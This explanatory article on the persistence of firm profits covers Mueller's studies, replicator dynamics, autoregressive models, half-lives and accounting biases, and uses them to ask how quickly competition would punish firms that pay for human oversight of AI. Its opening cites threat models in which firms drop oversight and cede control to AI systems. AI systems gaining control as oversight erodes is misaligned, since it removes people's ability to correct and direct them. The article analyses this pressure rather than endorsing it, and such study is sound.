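# The persistence of firm profits and what it implies for costly human oversight of AI

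## What are abnormal profits, and what is competition supposed to do to them?

Profit persistence is the tendency of some firms to earn more or less than other firms for many years in a row. The economist Dennis Mueller started research on it with a 1977 paper, and economists have since used it mainly to judge how competitive an economy is. It also bears on how quickly competition removes firms that keep a practice that costs them money.

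One such practice is human oversight of AI, in which people inside a firm review or approve the work of AI systems, or can stop it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI systems, possibly so far that they can no longer compete. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a hypothetical story in which firms drop oversight to be more efficient and outcompete those that resist. How soon any of this would happen depends on how strong competition is, and the long record of company profits is one source of evidence on that.

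### Profit rate, norm and abnormal profit

Large firms earn more dollars of profit simply because they are large, so economists compare firms by their profit rate. This is the year's profit divided by the firm's total assets, which are everything it owns, including buildings, machines, inventory and cash. Accountants call it return on assets. The norm is the profit rate that a researcher takes as the competitive level, usually the average or median of all firms in that year. A firm's abnormal profit is its profit rate minus the norm, and it can be negative.

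Three invented firms show how this works. Their average profit rate is 9 percent and their median is 8 percent.

| Firm | Assets | Profit | Profit rate | Abnormal profit, norm = average | Abnormal profit, norm = median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 million | $32 million | 16% | +7 points | +8 points |
| B | $50 million | $4 million | 8% | −1 point | 0 |
| C | $400 million | $12 million | 3% | −6 points | −5 points |

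Firm C earns three times as many dollars as firm B but has the lowest profit rate. Firm B's profit rate is slightly below normal when measured against the average and exactly normal when measured against the median, because one very profitable firm raises the average without changing the median.

Firm C also makes an ordinary profit, but its abnormal profit is negative. Its owners earned $12 million on $400 million, while the average rate would have earned them $36 million. Economists count that forgone return as a cost, so when Nag (2022), in *Principles of Microeconomics*, describes competitive firms as ending up at a "zero-profit point", zero profit means a normal profit. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Abnormal Profit*, a glossary for utility regulators, defines abnormal profit as profit beyond what the firm needs to continue production.

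Nobody can observe that minimum directly, so researchers use the average instead. Cable and Gschwandtner (2004), in *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, do this for 156 American companies from 1950 to 1999, and point out that subtracting each year's average also removes the effect of booms and recessions. They then divide the gap by the average, so firm A's 7-point gap in the table would become 0.78 (7 divided by 9). Readers comparing studies need to check which version each one uses.

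The stand-in misses any abnormal profit that all the firms in a group share. The firms' gaps from their own average add up to zero, so a group in which every firm earned the same monopoly profit would show no abnormal profit. Investors also want a higher return from a business that may fail, so part of firm A's 7 points may only be compensation for risk.

### Entry, exit, selection and imitation

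Economists usually name four forces that should pull profit rates back to the norm. The most familiar is entry. If firm A earns 16 percent, outsiders have a reason to build capacity in its market, which raises supply and lowers the price until the business pays no better than others. Patents, scale or loyal customers can keep newcomers out. The threat of entry may also lower profits even if no one enters. In one common reading of the statistical models, which Cable and Gschwandtner describe and which has its critics, profits depend on this threat, and the threat depends on last year's profits.

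Exit is the same process in reverse. Firms that lose money close or move their capital elsewhere, supply shrinks, and the price rises until the remaining firms earn a normal return.

Selection is a change in an industry's make-up that occurs because some firms grow while others shrink or close, even if no firm changes its methods. The idea goes back to *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950). Alchian argued that economists can predict what firms do even if no firm can know in advance which action will bring the most profit, because firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck led to the result. He gives the example of thousands of travellers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still travelling are on that road, though none of them knew in advance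 which road to take.

Another of Alchian's examples is similar to the case of a costly practice. Wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he does not adjust his labour force. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest and a better chance of survival. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls, even though no firm has changed its own.

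Alchian attached conditions that matter for any forecast. The test is relative. The prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf", so a cost that every firm in a market carries disadvantages none of them. The test also applies to the firm as a whole, so a company with one expensive habit and a very good product may outlast a thriftier rival. Long survival also proves little by itself. Alchian cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone.

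The remaining force is imitation, which differs from selection because firms do change. They copy what successful companies have in common. Alchian explained business conventions such as standard markups and "orthodox" accounting ratios this way. He thought uncertainty made copying attractive because it spares managers decisions they might later be blamed for. This copying is crude, so if the most successful firms in an industry happen to keep a costly practice, imitators may well copy that too.

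Of these forces, entry and exit act on profits, while imitation and selection act on firms' practices. Entry and exit change how much an industry supplies, and therefore the price, which affects every firm in the market whatever its methods. When a few weak firms exit, the price recovers for those that remain, which can keep another firm with the same bad practices in business. Imitation changes the method a firm uses, and selection shifts output from firms that use one method to firms that use another. The two kinds of force overlap somewhat, since a new firm may bring a cheaper method and a firm that closes takes its methods with it.

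Profit rates could therefore converge completely while a costly practice stayed in place, if every firm in the industry kept it. A practice could also vanish from an industry while large gaps in profit remained, for example because patents protected some firms.

### The replicator equation

The usual formula for selection is the replicator equation, which comes from the mathematics of evolution:

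dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a firm's market share, dx/dt is how fast that share changes, f is the firm's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of all firms in the market, weighted by market share. A firm's share grows in proportion to its current size and to its advantage over the average, so a firm exactly at the average keeps its share. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, applied the equation to a population of competing firms.

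Fitness needs a meaning in business terms, and Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, set out the standard one. All firms sell at the same price p, and a given firm makes each unit at cost C. It puts a fixed part of its profit per unit into new capacity, so it grows at the rate k(p − C), where k stands for how much growth a dollar of unit profit buys. If that growth rate takes the place of f, the price cancels out:

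dx/dt = kx(C̄ − C)

where C̄ is the average cost in the market. Firms with below-average costs gain share, and firms with above-average costs lose it.

Suppose two firms each have half the market. Lean makes a unit for $90. Careful makes it for $92 because it pays for a practice that Lean does without. Let k be 0.01, so that each dollar of profit per unit adds 1 percentage point to annual growth. At a price of $100, Lean grows by 10 percent a year and Careful by 8 percent. The average is 9 percent, Lean is 1 percentage point above it, and Lean's share rises by 0.5 × 1, or half a percentage point, in the first year. The ratio of Lean's share to Careful's grows by about 2 percent a year, so Careful still has about a third of the market after 35 years and about a tenth after 110. The value of k is made up, and the speed of this change depends on it. If k were ten times as large, Careful would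 be down to a tenth in 11 years.

A high-cost firm can survive for a long time in a growing market. Careful grows throughout this example and loses share only because Lean grows faster. But the price can stay near $100 only if demand grows as fast as their combined output. In a market of constant size, the new capacity would push the price down to the average cost, which is $91 at the start. Lean would then grow by 1 percent a year, while Careful would shrink by 1 percent and lose a dollar on every unit. Their market shares would change exactly as before, but Careful would now be making the losses that, according to Alchian, eliminate firms.

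The equation also implies that selection is slow when firms have similar costs. The average cost falls at a rate equal to k times the variance of costs across firms, which economists call Fisher's principle after the biologist Ronald Fisher. For Lean and Careful, the average cost falls by one cent a year at the start, then more slowly as Careful shrinks and the market becomes more uniform.

The underlying growth rule, that firms expand using the profits they keep, owes most to Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), they argued that the most profitable firms come to dominate because their retained earnings grow fastest. Winter and Nelson's book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), names Alchian as a forerunner and replaces the perfectly calculating textbook firm with one that follows habitual rules and searches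 for better ones. In their simulations, winners gain advantages that make further winning more likely. But industries became less concentrated when firms searched mainly by imitating others, plausibly because copying closes cost gaps before selection can act on them.

The tests that Cantner and colleagues review give the equation little support in company data. A study of the Italian steel industry found no convincing sign of it, and estimates for the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave mixed results. The equation did better in one narrow market, German compact cars, where the researchers measured fitness by quality relative to price. Measurement may be part of the problem, because an industry in the statistics combines separate markets and most firms sell several products. Cantner and colleagues also propose that a high-cost supplier can gain share merely because its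 main customer is doing well.

Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, accepts the evidence that wide gaps in productivity last for a very long time, and that industries improve mostly because firms learn and only residually because business shifts toward better firms. There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that competition favors efficient firms. Blume and Easley show that prices change as firms grow and shrink, that this can alter which firms are most profitable, and that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

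Profit rates are a broader measure than market shares because all four forces affect them. In *The persistence of profits above the norm*, a chapter first published in 1986, Mueller (2010) describes how profit rates should behave if competition works. Capital moves toward profits and away from losses until returns, adjusted for risk, are equal. New shocks keep arriving, so the rates are never all equal at once, but each firm's rate should move toward a common level and every abnormal profit should be temporary.

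Economic theory does not settle how long abnormal profits last, as Cable and Gschwandtner remark. Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, pooled 36 papers on the question and found a "mediocre degree of persistence". Crespo-Cuaresma and Gschwandtner mention barriers to entry and exit, the advantages of being first in a market, and outside shocks as reasons why a firm might stay above or below the norm for long periods. A slow return to the norm is a sign that the four forces together are weak, but it does not identify the weak one, so a costly practice could be under more or less pressure from imitation than one would infer from the profit figures.

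## How is the speed of convergence measured?

Mueller (1977) examined whether unusually high profits disappear over time by following 472 large American corporations for 24 years, starting in 1949. Most earlier work compared firms or industries at a single point in time, for example to see whether industries with few sellers earned more. Wiberg (2009), in *Persistence of Profits and the Systematic Search for Knowledge*, relays the economist Paul Geroski's objection that figures for one year do not show whether a high profit is already falling. A government that acts against it may therefore be treating a problem that competition would have solved.

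### Transition probabilities and time trends

The 1977 paper used two methods, as Cable and Gschwandtner note. One relied on transition probabilities, the chances that a firm in one profit class this year will be in another class next year. Suppose a firm in the more profitable half has an 80 percent chance of staying there next year, and a firm in the less profitable half has a 20 percent chance of moving up. If those chances were the same for every firm regardless of its history, 68 percent of the firms that began in the upper half would be there after two years, 54 percent after five, and about 50 percent after ten. So if 65 percent are there after ten years, some firms probably have a lasting advantage that is not reflected in the yearly chances.

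Mueller also fitted a time trend to each company's profits and worked out the level the trend was approaching. A straight line is no use for this, because a line that slopes down toward the competitive return keeps going down after it gets there. Mueller (1983), in *The Determinants of Persistent Profits*, a report for the US Federal Trade Commission, used a curve that flattens out:

π(t) = a + b/t

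Here π(t) is abnormal profit in year t, a is the level at which the firm settles, and b is the temporary part in year 1. The temporary part falls to half of b in year 2 and a tenth of b in year 10.

The report began with the 1,000 largest companies of 1950, for which the Commission had unusually detailed sales figures. The Commission later ran a similar survey for 1972, when only 583 of the companies were still independent. Other firms had bought 384 of them, 19 had gone into liquidation, and Mueller could not trace the remaining 14. Larger companies were more likely to survive, with 84 percent of the 200 largest surviving but fewer than half of the smallest 500. Large companies in this period rarely disappeared because they ran out of money, though some may have sold themselves because they were doing badly.

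Mueller used 602 companies with complete figures for 1950 to 1972, most of them survivors from the 1950 list. The profit rate was after-tax profit plus interest payments, divided by total assets. Adding interest back keeps a firm from looking less profitable just because it borrowed to build its factories. Mueller ranked the companies by their average profit rate in 1950–52, split them into six groups of about 100, and fitted the curve to each company separately. The table gives the path implied by each group's average estimates, with abnormal profit as a percentage of the average profit rate.

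| Group, by profit in 1950–52 | Year 1 | Year 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | +78 | +37 | +32 |
| Second | +31 | +11 | +9 |
| Third | +7 | −1 | −2 |
| Fourth | −15 | −6 | −5 |
| Fifth | −32 | −14 | −12 |
| Lowest | −68 | −27 | −23 |

If the average profit rate were 9 percent, the top group would settle at about 11.9 percent and the bottom group at about 6.9 percent. Most of the movement happens in the first ten years, and the groups finish in the order in which they started. Mueller called the idea that all profit rates end up at one competitive level the "competitive environment hypothesis". It requires profit rates to converge quickly and to the same level. They converged quickly but to different levels, so Mueller rejected the hypothesis. The 1977 paper had found a similar pattern, with the most profitable eighth of companies settling 46 percent above the average before tax.

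Companies within each group also varied a good deal. Over the period, profits tended to rise further at a third of the 100 most profitable companies and fell further at 17 of the 100 least profitable.

Mueller also tried to estimate how far the average profit rate lies from the competitive one. If a company earns the competitive return, plus or minus luck, its profit rate should be as likely to rise as to fall. The fourth group came closest to this, with profit rates tending to fall at 49 companies and rise at 51. Its profit rate settled about 5 percent below the average. If that is the competitive level, the top group is 37 percent above it, compared with 32 percent above the average.

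### The standard model

The curve a + b/t treats 1950 as the only year in which anything unusual happened. If a company had a windfall in 1961, the curve has no way to let it fade, and the windfall counts as noise. The model that most researchers now use lets the profits of any year fade in the years that follow. It goes back to Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), a book on the largest American manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 that grew out of the same project. Eklund and Lappi (2018), in *Product regulations and persistence of profits*, set out how it works. They split a firm's profit rate in year t into three parts:

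profit rate(t) = c + p + s(t)

The competitive return c is the same for every firm. The permanent rent p belongs to one firm and does not change. "Rent" is another word for abnormal profit, and p is negative for a firm with a lasting disadvantage. The temporary rent s(t) changes every year. A share λ of last year's temporary rent survives, and new luck u(t), good or bad, comes on top:

s(t) = λs(t−1) + u(t)

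Researchers cannot observe s directly, but they can eliminate it. Subtracting the norm, which stands in for c, leaves the firm's abnormal profit:

π(t) = p + s(t)

Last year's temporary rent was therefore last year's abnormal profit minus p. Putting that into the equation for s(t) gives

π(t) = p + λ[π(t−1) − p] + u(t)

and collecting the constant terms gives the equation that researchers estimate:

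π(t) = α + λπ(t−1) + u(t), where α = p(1 − λ)

Solving the last expression for p gives the long-run projected profit, p = α/(1 − λ). Statisticians call the model first-order autoregressive because it relates each value in a series to the value one period earlier.

Researchers can estimate the speed of convergence for a single firm from its abnormal profits alone. With 23 years of figures, they can plot 22 points, each showing one year's abnormal profit against the previous year's, and draw the best-fitting straight line through them. The slope is λ, the intercept is α, and p is the level of abnormal profit at which the line predicts no change from one year to the next. Most studies do this for every firm and report the average λ and the number of firms whose p differs significantly from zero.

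Suppose firm D starts with an abnormal profit of 10 points, a p of 4 and a λ of 0.5. Its α is then 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. Without further luck, its abnormal profit is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 points in the next year, then 5.5, then 4.75. The 6 temporary points halve every year and the 4 permanent points remain, so firm D never gets back to the norm. Firm E also starts at 10 points, but all of its abnormal profit is temporary and fades slowly, with a λ of 0.9.

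| Year | Firm D (p = 4, λ = 0.5) | Firm E (p = 0, λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 4.75 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

A low λ means that a firm's profit rate converges quickly to its long-run level, but λ does not measure how high that level is. Firm D earns more than firm E from the ninth year on, even though λ alone would suggest that D faces much stronger competition.

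The model only works if λ lies between −1 and 1. At exactly 1, the effects of luck would last forever and the firm would have no level to settle at. Just below 1, p becomes very imprecise, because the formula divides by 1 − λ, which is then small. With α at 0.2, a λ of 0.95 gives a p of 4 points, and a λ of 0.98 gives 10. A negative λ means that a bad year tends to follow a good one.

Some researchers also include profits from two or more years back, which allows for cycles. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, tried up to four years of past profits for 85 American companies that survived from 1950 to 1999. One year was enough for 78 percent, by a standard criterion that penalizes extra terms. For the rest, λ is the sum of the coefficients on all the earlier years, and profits may not return smoothly to their long-run level.

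The long-run level is also a projection, and a firm may never reach it. Cable and Gschwandtner describe American Home Products, whose profits stayed above the norm and rose gently for forty years before reversing sharply in the 1990s. The model gives every year equal weight, so it still projected lasting profits above the norm even though the company no longer earned them.

### Half-life

A λ of 0.5 means that half of any temporary profit is left after a year. For other values, the half-life, the time in which half of it fades, is easier to picture. After n years a share λⁿ remains, and setting that share to one half gives

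half-life = ln 0.5 / ln λ

*Corporate Profitability and the Dynamics of Competition in Emerging Markets* (Glen, Lee and Singh, 2002) collects average values of λ from many studies, and three of the values below come from it. The average was about 0.27 in seven developing countries, 0.46 in studies of richer countries, and 0.54 in a study of almost 13,000 American firms. The value of 0.8 represents an unusually persistent firm. Gschwandtner found a λ between 0.6 and 1 for 10 of the 85 American survivors.

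| λ | Half-life in years | Share left after 3 years | Share left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.46 | 0.9 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.54 | 1.1 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 51% | 33% |

Companies report these profits once a year, so nobody can observe a half-life of six months directly. Such a half-life means that well over half of the temporary profit has gone by the next annual report. A half-life describes only the temporary part of profit. Firm D has a half-life of one year, but its total abnormal profit takes about two and a half years to fall from 10 points to 5, and it never falls to 2.5.

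The half-life is more sensitive to λ when λ is high. Raising λ from 0.27 to 0.46 adds about four months, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the half-life, to 6.6 years. Errors in λ therefore matter far more for persistent firms, and several known biases affect the estimates.

An average λ can also mislead when firms differ. Six of Gschwandtner's 85 surviving firms had a negative λ, which lowers the average and makes profits look less persistent than they are. Taking absolute values raises the average from 0.34 to 0.37. Negative values were more common among 72 companies that left the market before 1999, and taking absolute values raises their average from 0.19 to 0.31.

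### Does λ measure competition?

The derivation above treats some profits as temporary, but it doesn't explain why they fade and contains nothing about competition. Geroski's *Modeling persistent profitability* (1990), a chapter in a book that Mueller edited, explains the fading by the threat of entry, which can hold profits down even if nobody enters. Researchers can count the firms that enter but cannot observe the threat, a problem that was already central to the model in Geroski and Jacquemin's *The Persistence of Profits* (1988).

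Geroski's solution was to write down the unobserved threat and then eliminate it. A simple version has two equations. In the first, abnormal profit falls from one year to the next in proportion to the threat of entry, E:

π(t) = π(t−1) − gE(t) + u(t)

In the second, the threat depends on how far last year's profit was above p, which now stands for the level at which entry stops being attractive:

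E(t) = h[π(t−1) − p]

Substituting the second equation into the first removes E:

π(t) = ghp + (1 − gh)π(t−1) + u(t)

This is the standard model again, with λ = 1 − gh and α = ghp. If gh is 0.5, a firm at 10 points with a p of 4 loses half of the 6-point difference and drops to 7, as firm D did. Economists call such an equation a reduced form, which is what remains of a larger model after they eliminate the variables they cannot observe.

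On this reading, λ is low when outsiders respond strongly to profits (a large h) or when their response cuts profits sharply (a large g). The estimates cannot distinguish between these two causes. A high p would reflect barriers to entry.

The entry-threat interpretation has critics. Cable and Jackson (2008), in *The Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, had reservations about how economists interpret the standard model, and proposed a method that starts from a different concept of competition and follows each firm's long-run trend. Cable and Mueller (2008), in *Testing for Persistence of Profits' Differences Across Firms*, examined long series for American and British companies. They concluded that the patterns fit a larger and more complicated set of models of competition than economists had assumed, which is more telling because Mueller was one of the authors. They single out innovation,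 mergers and business cycles as complications.

The same equation also follows from splitting profit into permanent and temporary parts, without assuming any entrants. If a strike lowers a company's profit by 5 points one year and ends before the next, its profit recovers at once, which pushes its estimated λ toward zero even though no competitor did anything. A low λ may therefore mean that rivals act fast, or just that most disturbances to profit are short-lived on their own. We cannot tell which from one company's figures.

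The equation also does not identify where lasting profits come from. Glen and colleagues note that it gives the same result for a firm with monopoly power as for one that is continuously well managed. The model assumes that λ stays the same throughout the years studied, which Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner (2008), in *Explaining the persistence of profits*, call unrealistic for periods of 20 years or more. They let λ vary with the characteristics of the firm and its industry.

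These objections weaken λ more as a measure of competitive pressure than as a description of how long unusual profits and losses last. A λ of 0.2 still means that most of an unusual profit or loss is gone a year later, whatever the reason.

### The American results for 1950 to 1972

*The Dynamics of Company Profits*, the 1990 book that contains Geroski's chapter, applied the method to seven countries. Glen and colleagues tabulate the American results, which cover 551 companies from 1950 to 1972. The average λ was 0.183, which implies a half-life of about five months. About 82 percent of a temporary profit or loss was gone after a year and about 97 percent after two.

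Of the 551 companies, 125 (22.7 percent) had a long-run projected profit, p, significantly above the norm, and 149 (27.0 percent) had one significantly below it. If every company were heading for the norm, a test at the 5 percent level would flag only about 28 by chance, but it flagged 274, nearly half. The correlation between a company's initial profit and its long-run projected profit was 0.58. It would have been close to zero if competition had removed all of the early differences, and close to 1 if they had all been permanent.

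The average λ in this study is low compared with others in the literature. Gschwandtner reports that Mueller's 1986 book, which covers the same years, found an average of 0.49. The book measured each firm's gap as a fraction of the average profit rate, while the 1990 study used the firm's return on capital without that adjustment. A λ of 0.49 means a half-life of nearly a year, more than twice as long as five months. Only a quarter of a temporary profit would still remain after two years, so the contrast between quick fading and lasting gaps holds with either figure.

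Fifty years of data for the American survivors show a similar pattern. The most profitable third started with profits 47 percent above the norm, and Gschwandtner projected that their profits would settle 35 percent above it, although the average λ of 0.34 implies that two-thirds of a temporary profit disappears within a year.

The two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about competition. For 413 American companies from 1964 to 1980, the average λ was 0.475, well above the 0.183 for 1950 to 1972, which would normally suggest weaker competition. But the correlation between initial and long-run profit was only 0.28, so early differences predicted much less about where companies ended up. Glen and colleagues report that Hiroyuki Odagiri and Hideki Yamawaki, who compared the two periods, gave more weight to the long run than to λ and judged competition to have been stronger in the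 later period.

For a firm that pays for human oversight of AI, the relevant measure is the long-run one, p. The firm's oversight cost, the profit it gives up as a share of its assets, recurs every year, so it lowers p and doesn't affect how fast a temporary loss fades. Suppose a firm would settle 1 point above the norm without oversight, and oversight costs it 2 points. It then settles 1 point below the norm, and a low λ means only that it gets there sooner. Whether it can stay there depends on its owners, its rivals and its cash. The 149 companies with projections significantly below the norm had all lasted the full 23 years, so a large firm can survive a lower profit rate for a long time. It is harder to say how many others tried and failed, because a sample of companies with complete records leaves out those that disappeared.

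## What can make the measured speed wrong?

Companies that disappeared are one source of error in these estimates. Another is the profit figures, which come from company accounts that follow rules written for other purposes. Most studies also have only about 20 years of figures per firm. Some errors make persistence look too high and others too low, and they can affect λ and p differently.

### Accounting profit and economic profit

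Money spent on research or advertising often pays off for years, so economists count it as an investment. But American accounting rules make firms deduct it in full in the year they spend it, and it never appears among their assets.

Suppose firm F has $100 million of buildings and machines, and at the start of every year it spends $20 million on research that pays off over five years. After deducting that spending it earns $16 million, so its accounts show a profit rate of 16 percent. An economist would record the research as an asset and write off a fifth of it each year. Write-offs on the last five years of research also total $20 million, so the profit is still $16 million. But the research adds $60 million of assets (20 + 16 + 12 + 8 + 4), so the profit rate is 10 percent. A rival that earns $16 million on $160 million of machines is equally profitable, but its accounts show a rate 6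 points lower than F's every year.

That gap never fades, so it raises firm F's p. Changes in research spending distort λ. If firm F doubles its research for one year, and we ignore any extra sales, its recorded profit rate drops from 16 percent to −4 percent and returns to 16 percent the next year. If research were recorded as an asset, the rate would drop from 10 percent to about 7 percent and stay there for five years. Unrecorded assets can therefore make lasting differences between firms look too large and temporary ones seem to fade too quickly.

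Accountants would treat spending on human oversight the same way. Reviewers' salaries reduce this year's profit, and any trust the reviewers earn with customers never appears as an asset.

*On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits* (Fisher and McGowan, 1983) is the best-known attack on accounting figures. It compares the accounting rate with the economic rate of return, which is the interest rate at which an investment's future cash flows are worth what it cost. In its examples every investment had an economic rate of 15 percent, but the accounting rate came out as high as 25.9 percent. The two rates agreed only if the firm grew by 15 percent a year. A slower-growing firm has older machines, which it has mostly written off, so its profit looks large next to its recorded assets. Fisher and McGowan concluded that nobody can use accounting rates to "infer anything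 about relative economic profitability".

Long and Ravenscraft (1983), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, thought this was greatly overstated. In *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data*, they pointed out that the 15 percent was a return on shareholders' equity, whereas the return on total assets in American manufacturing was 7.8 percent in 1978. Using 7.8 percent in the same examples reduced the largest error from 10.9 percentage points to 3.9. Most of the examples also assumed that firms write off their machines fastest in the early years, but a survey of 472 large manufacturers showed that they wrote off about 80 percent of their assets in equal yearly amounts. Under that method, the largest error was 1.8 points.

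Long and Ravenscraft also cite a 1971 study by Thomas Stauffer, which estimated economic rates of return for nine industries where large errors were likely, such as those with heavy research or advertising. The correlation between the accounting and economic rates was still 0.79. This is reassuring for comparisons between industries, though nine is a small sample. It is little evidence about λ, which depends on how one firm's profits move from year to year. Stauffer also expected large corrections to be rare because most American manufacturers did little research. That argument is weaker for software or drug companies today.

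Long and Ravenscraft preferred to measure profit as a share of sales. Fisher (1987), in *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power*, answered that this ratio has similar problems, because it too depends on how one values capital. He added that the errors are probably related to the variables researchers use to explain profits, so they would not average out.

The most direct evidence on λ comes from Holian and Reza (2010), *The Persistence of Accounting versus Economic Profit*, which estimated the standard model for 331 large American firms from 1989 to 2003, first with ordinary accounting profit and then with Economic Value Added (EVA). The consulting firm Stern Stewart calculates EVA by subtracting the cost of all the capital a firm uses, including its shareholders' money, and by correcting the accounts. One correction treats research and advertising as assets, as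 in the example of firm F.

| | Accounting profit | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Average λ | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Half-life implied by that λ | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Firms with λ significantly above zero | 76 | 214 |
| Average share of variation explained by last year's profit | 6% | 28% |
| Correlation between initial and long-run profit | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Holian and Reza's results suggest that one-off items in the accounts affect measured persistence more than profit smoothing does. One-off items are noise that vanishes by the next report, so they pull λ toward zero. Holian and Reza had expected the opposite, because smoothing moves part of one year's luck into the next, which should make accounting profits look more persistent. Mueller had argued that many accounting practices smooth profits, and managers also smooth them on purpose, to a degree that varies between countries.

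But EVA may overstate persistence. Noise would have to make up more than half of the variance of accounting profit to turn a λ of 0.53 into 0.23. Part of the difference probably arises because EVA spreads research costs over several years, which adds some persistence. The true λ may well lie between the two figures. Even at 0.53, about 85 percent of a temporary profit is gone after three years.

The long-run results depend less on the measure. The most profitable sixth of the firms lost about two-thirds of their initial advantage by either measure. The least profitable sixth made up 77 percent of their initial gap in accounting profit but only 46 percent in EVA, so ordinary accounts may overstate recovery from low profits. In a companion paper on the same firms, *Firm and industry effects in accounting versus economic profit data* (2011), Holian and Reza found that fixed differences between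 firms and industries explain about 17 percent of the variation in accounting profit and 50 percent of the variation in EVA, which also fits the idea that the accounts contain a lot of noise.

### Short records

Suppose a firm's abnormal profit is pure luck and nothing carries over from one year to the next, so its true λ is zero. A researcher with five years of figures has to estimate the firm's long-run level from the average of those same five years. The five gaps from that average must add up to zero, so if one year is 4 points above it, the other four are on average 1 point below. A good year therefore appears to lead to a bad one, and the estimated λ is about −0.25.

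The error is larger when λ is positive, because good years then come in runs, and a run raises the firm's average. When the run ends, the firm returns to its normal level but appears to have fallen below it. A standard approximation for the average error is −(1 + 3λ)/n, where n is the number of pairs of consecutive years. The table shows the average estimate to expect for records of 13, 23 and 50 years.

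| True λ | 12 pairs | 22 pairs | 49 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Short records therefore make persistence look too low, especially when it is high. Mueller's American studies had 22 pairs per firm. Correcting their averages with this formula raises 0.183 to about 0.26, which lengthens the half-life from five months to six. It raises 0.49 to about 0.62, which lengthens the half-life from 12 months to 17.

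This error could affect some comparisons between industries. *Profit Persistence in the Food Industry* (Gschwandtner and Hirsch, 2011) covers food processors in five European countries from 1996 to 2008, which gives 12 pairs per firm. The average λ ranged from 0.06 in Belgium to 0.23 in the United Kingdom, while most studies of whole manufacturing sectors had found averages above 0.4. Gschwandtner and Hirsch attributed the gap to fierce competition among food producers and the bargaining power of supermarket chains. But with 12 pairs, a true λ of 0.4 would produce an estimate of about 0.22, close to the results for France (0.19), Spain (0.20) and the United Kingdom. The manufacturing studies mostly covered 15 to 25 years, so their error was smaller. The food study's shorter records may explain much of the gap, although the Belgian and Italian figures are low even after allowing for this.

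### Pooled panels and the generalized method of moments

Researchers with data on many firms over few years often estimate one λ for all of them. If they fit a single line through all the firms' points, their estimate of λ is too high. Suppose half the firms have a p of 4 points and the other half a p of −4, and yearly luck has a standard deviation of 4 points and never lasts into the next year. The true λ is zero. But a firm that is above the norm this year probably belongs to the permanently better half, so it will probably be above the norm next year too. The slope of the line equals the permanent share of the variance, 16/(16 + 16), or 0.5.

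This upward bias does not really apply to the earlier studies in Mueller's tradition, although Gschwandtner and Hirsch (2016) raise it as an objection to them in *What drives firm profitability*. Those studies fitted a separate line to each firm, and each line's intercept accounts for that firm's p. Their estimates suffer from the short-record error, which biases them downward.

The obvious fix for a pooled panel is to subtract each firm's own average first, which economists call including firm effects. This brings back the problem of estimating an average from few years, which in pooled data is called Nickell bias, after the economist Stephen Nickell. Adding firms does not help, because each firm's average still depends on its own short record. *Profitability and profit persistence in EU food retailing*, by Hirsch, Lanter and Finger, covers 12,786 firms from France, Spain and Sweden but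 only nine years. With nine years of data, a true λ of 0.4 would be estimated at about 0.2.

The usual remedy is the generalized method of moments, or GMM, in a version that Manuel Arellano and Stephen Bond published in 1991. It starts from changes in profit instead of levels. Subtracting last year's version of the standard equation from this year's gives

π(t) − π(t−1) = λ[π(t−1) − π(t−2)] + u(t) − u(t−1)

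The firm's p has dropped out, so nobody needs to estimate it to find λ. Firm D from the earlier example went from 10 points to 7, 5.5 and 4.75. Its changes were −3, −1.5 and −0.75, each half of the one before, so λ is 0.5.

Real profits also contain luck, and last year's luck, u(t−1), now appears on both sides of the plus sign. After a lucky year, the change in the brackets is large and the error term is low, so an ordinary line through the points would be too flat. Arellano and Bond therefore used older profits to predict the change in the brackets. The profit of two years ago, π(t−2), came before last year's luck and cannot depend on it. In the simplest case the estimate is a ratio of two covariances:

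λ = cov[π(t−2), π(t) − π(t−1)] / cov[π(t−2), π(t−1) − π(t−2)]

Covariances of this kind are the "moments" in the method's name. GMM uses profits from three, four or more years ago in the same way and gives more weight to the more precise combinations.

The method assumes that luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next. A windfall contract that runs for two years would violate this assumption. The method also becomes unreliable when λ is close to 1, because an old profit level then predicts later changes poorly. A later version, system GMM, reduces this problem by also using past changes to predict levels. *Profit and viability persistence* (Gómez-Limón, Sánchez Cañizares and colleagues, 2023) applied system GMM to ten types of Spanish farms and found that high persistence was widespread, both in the return on assets and in a measure that counts opportunity costs.

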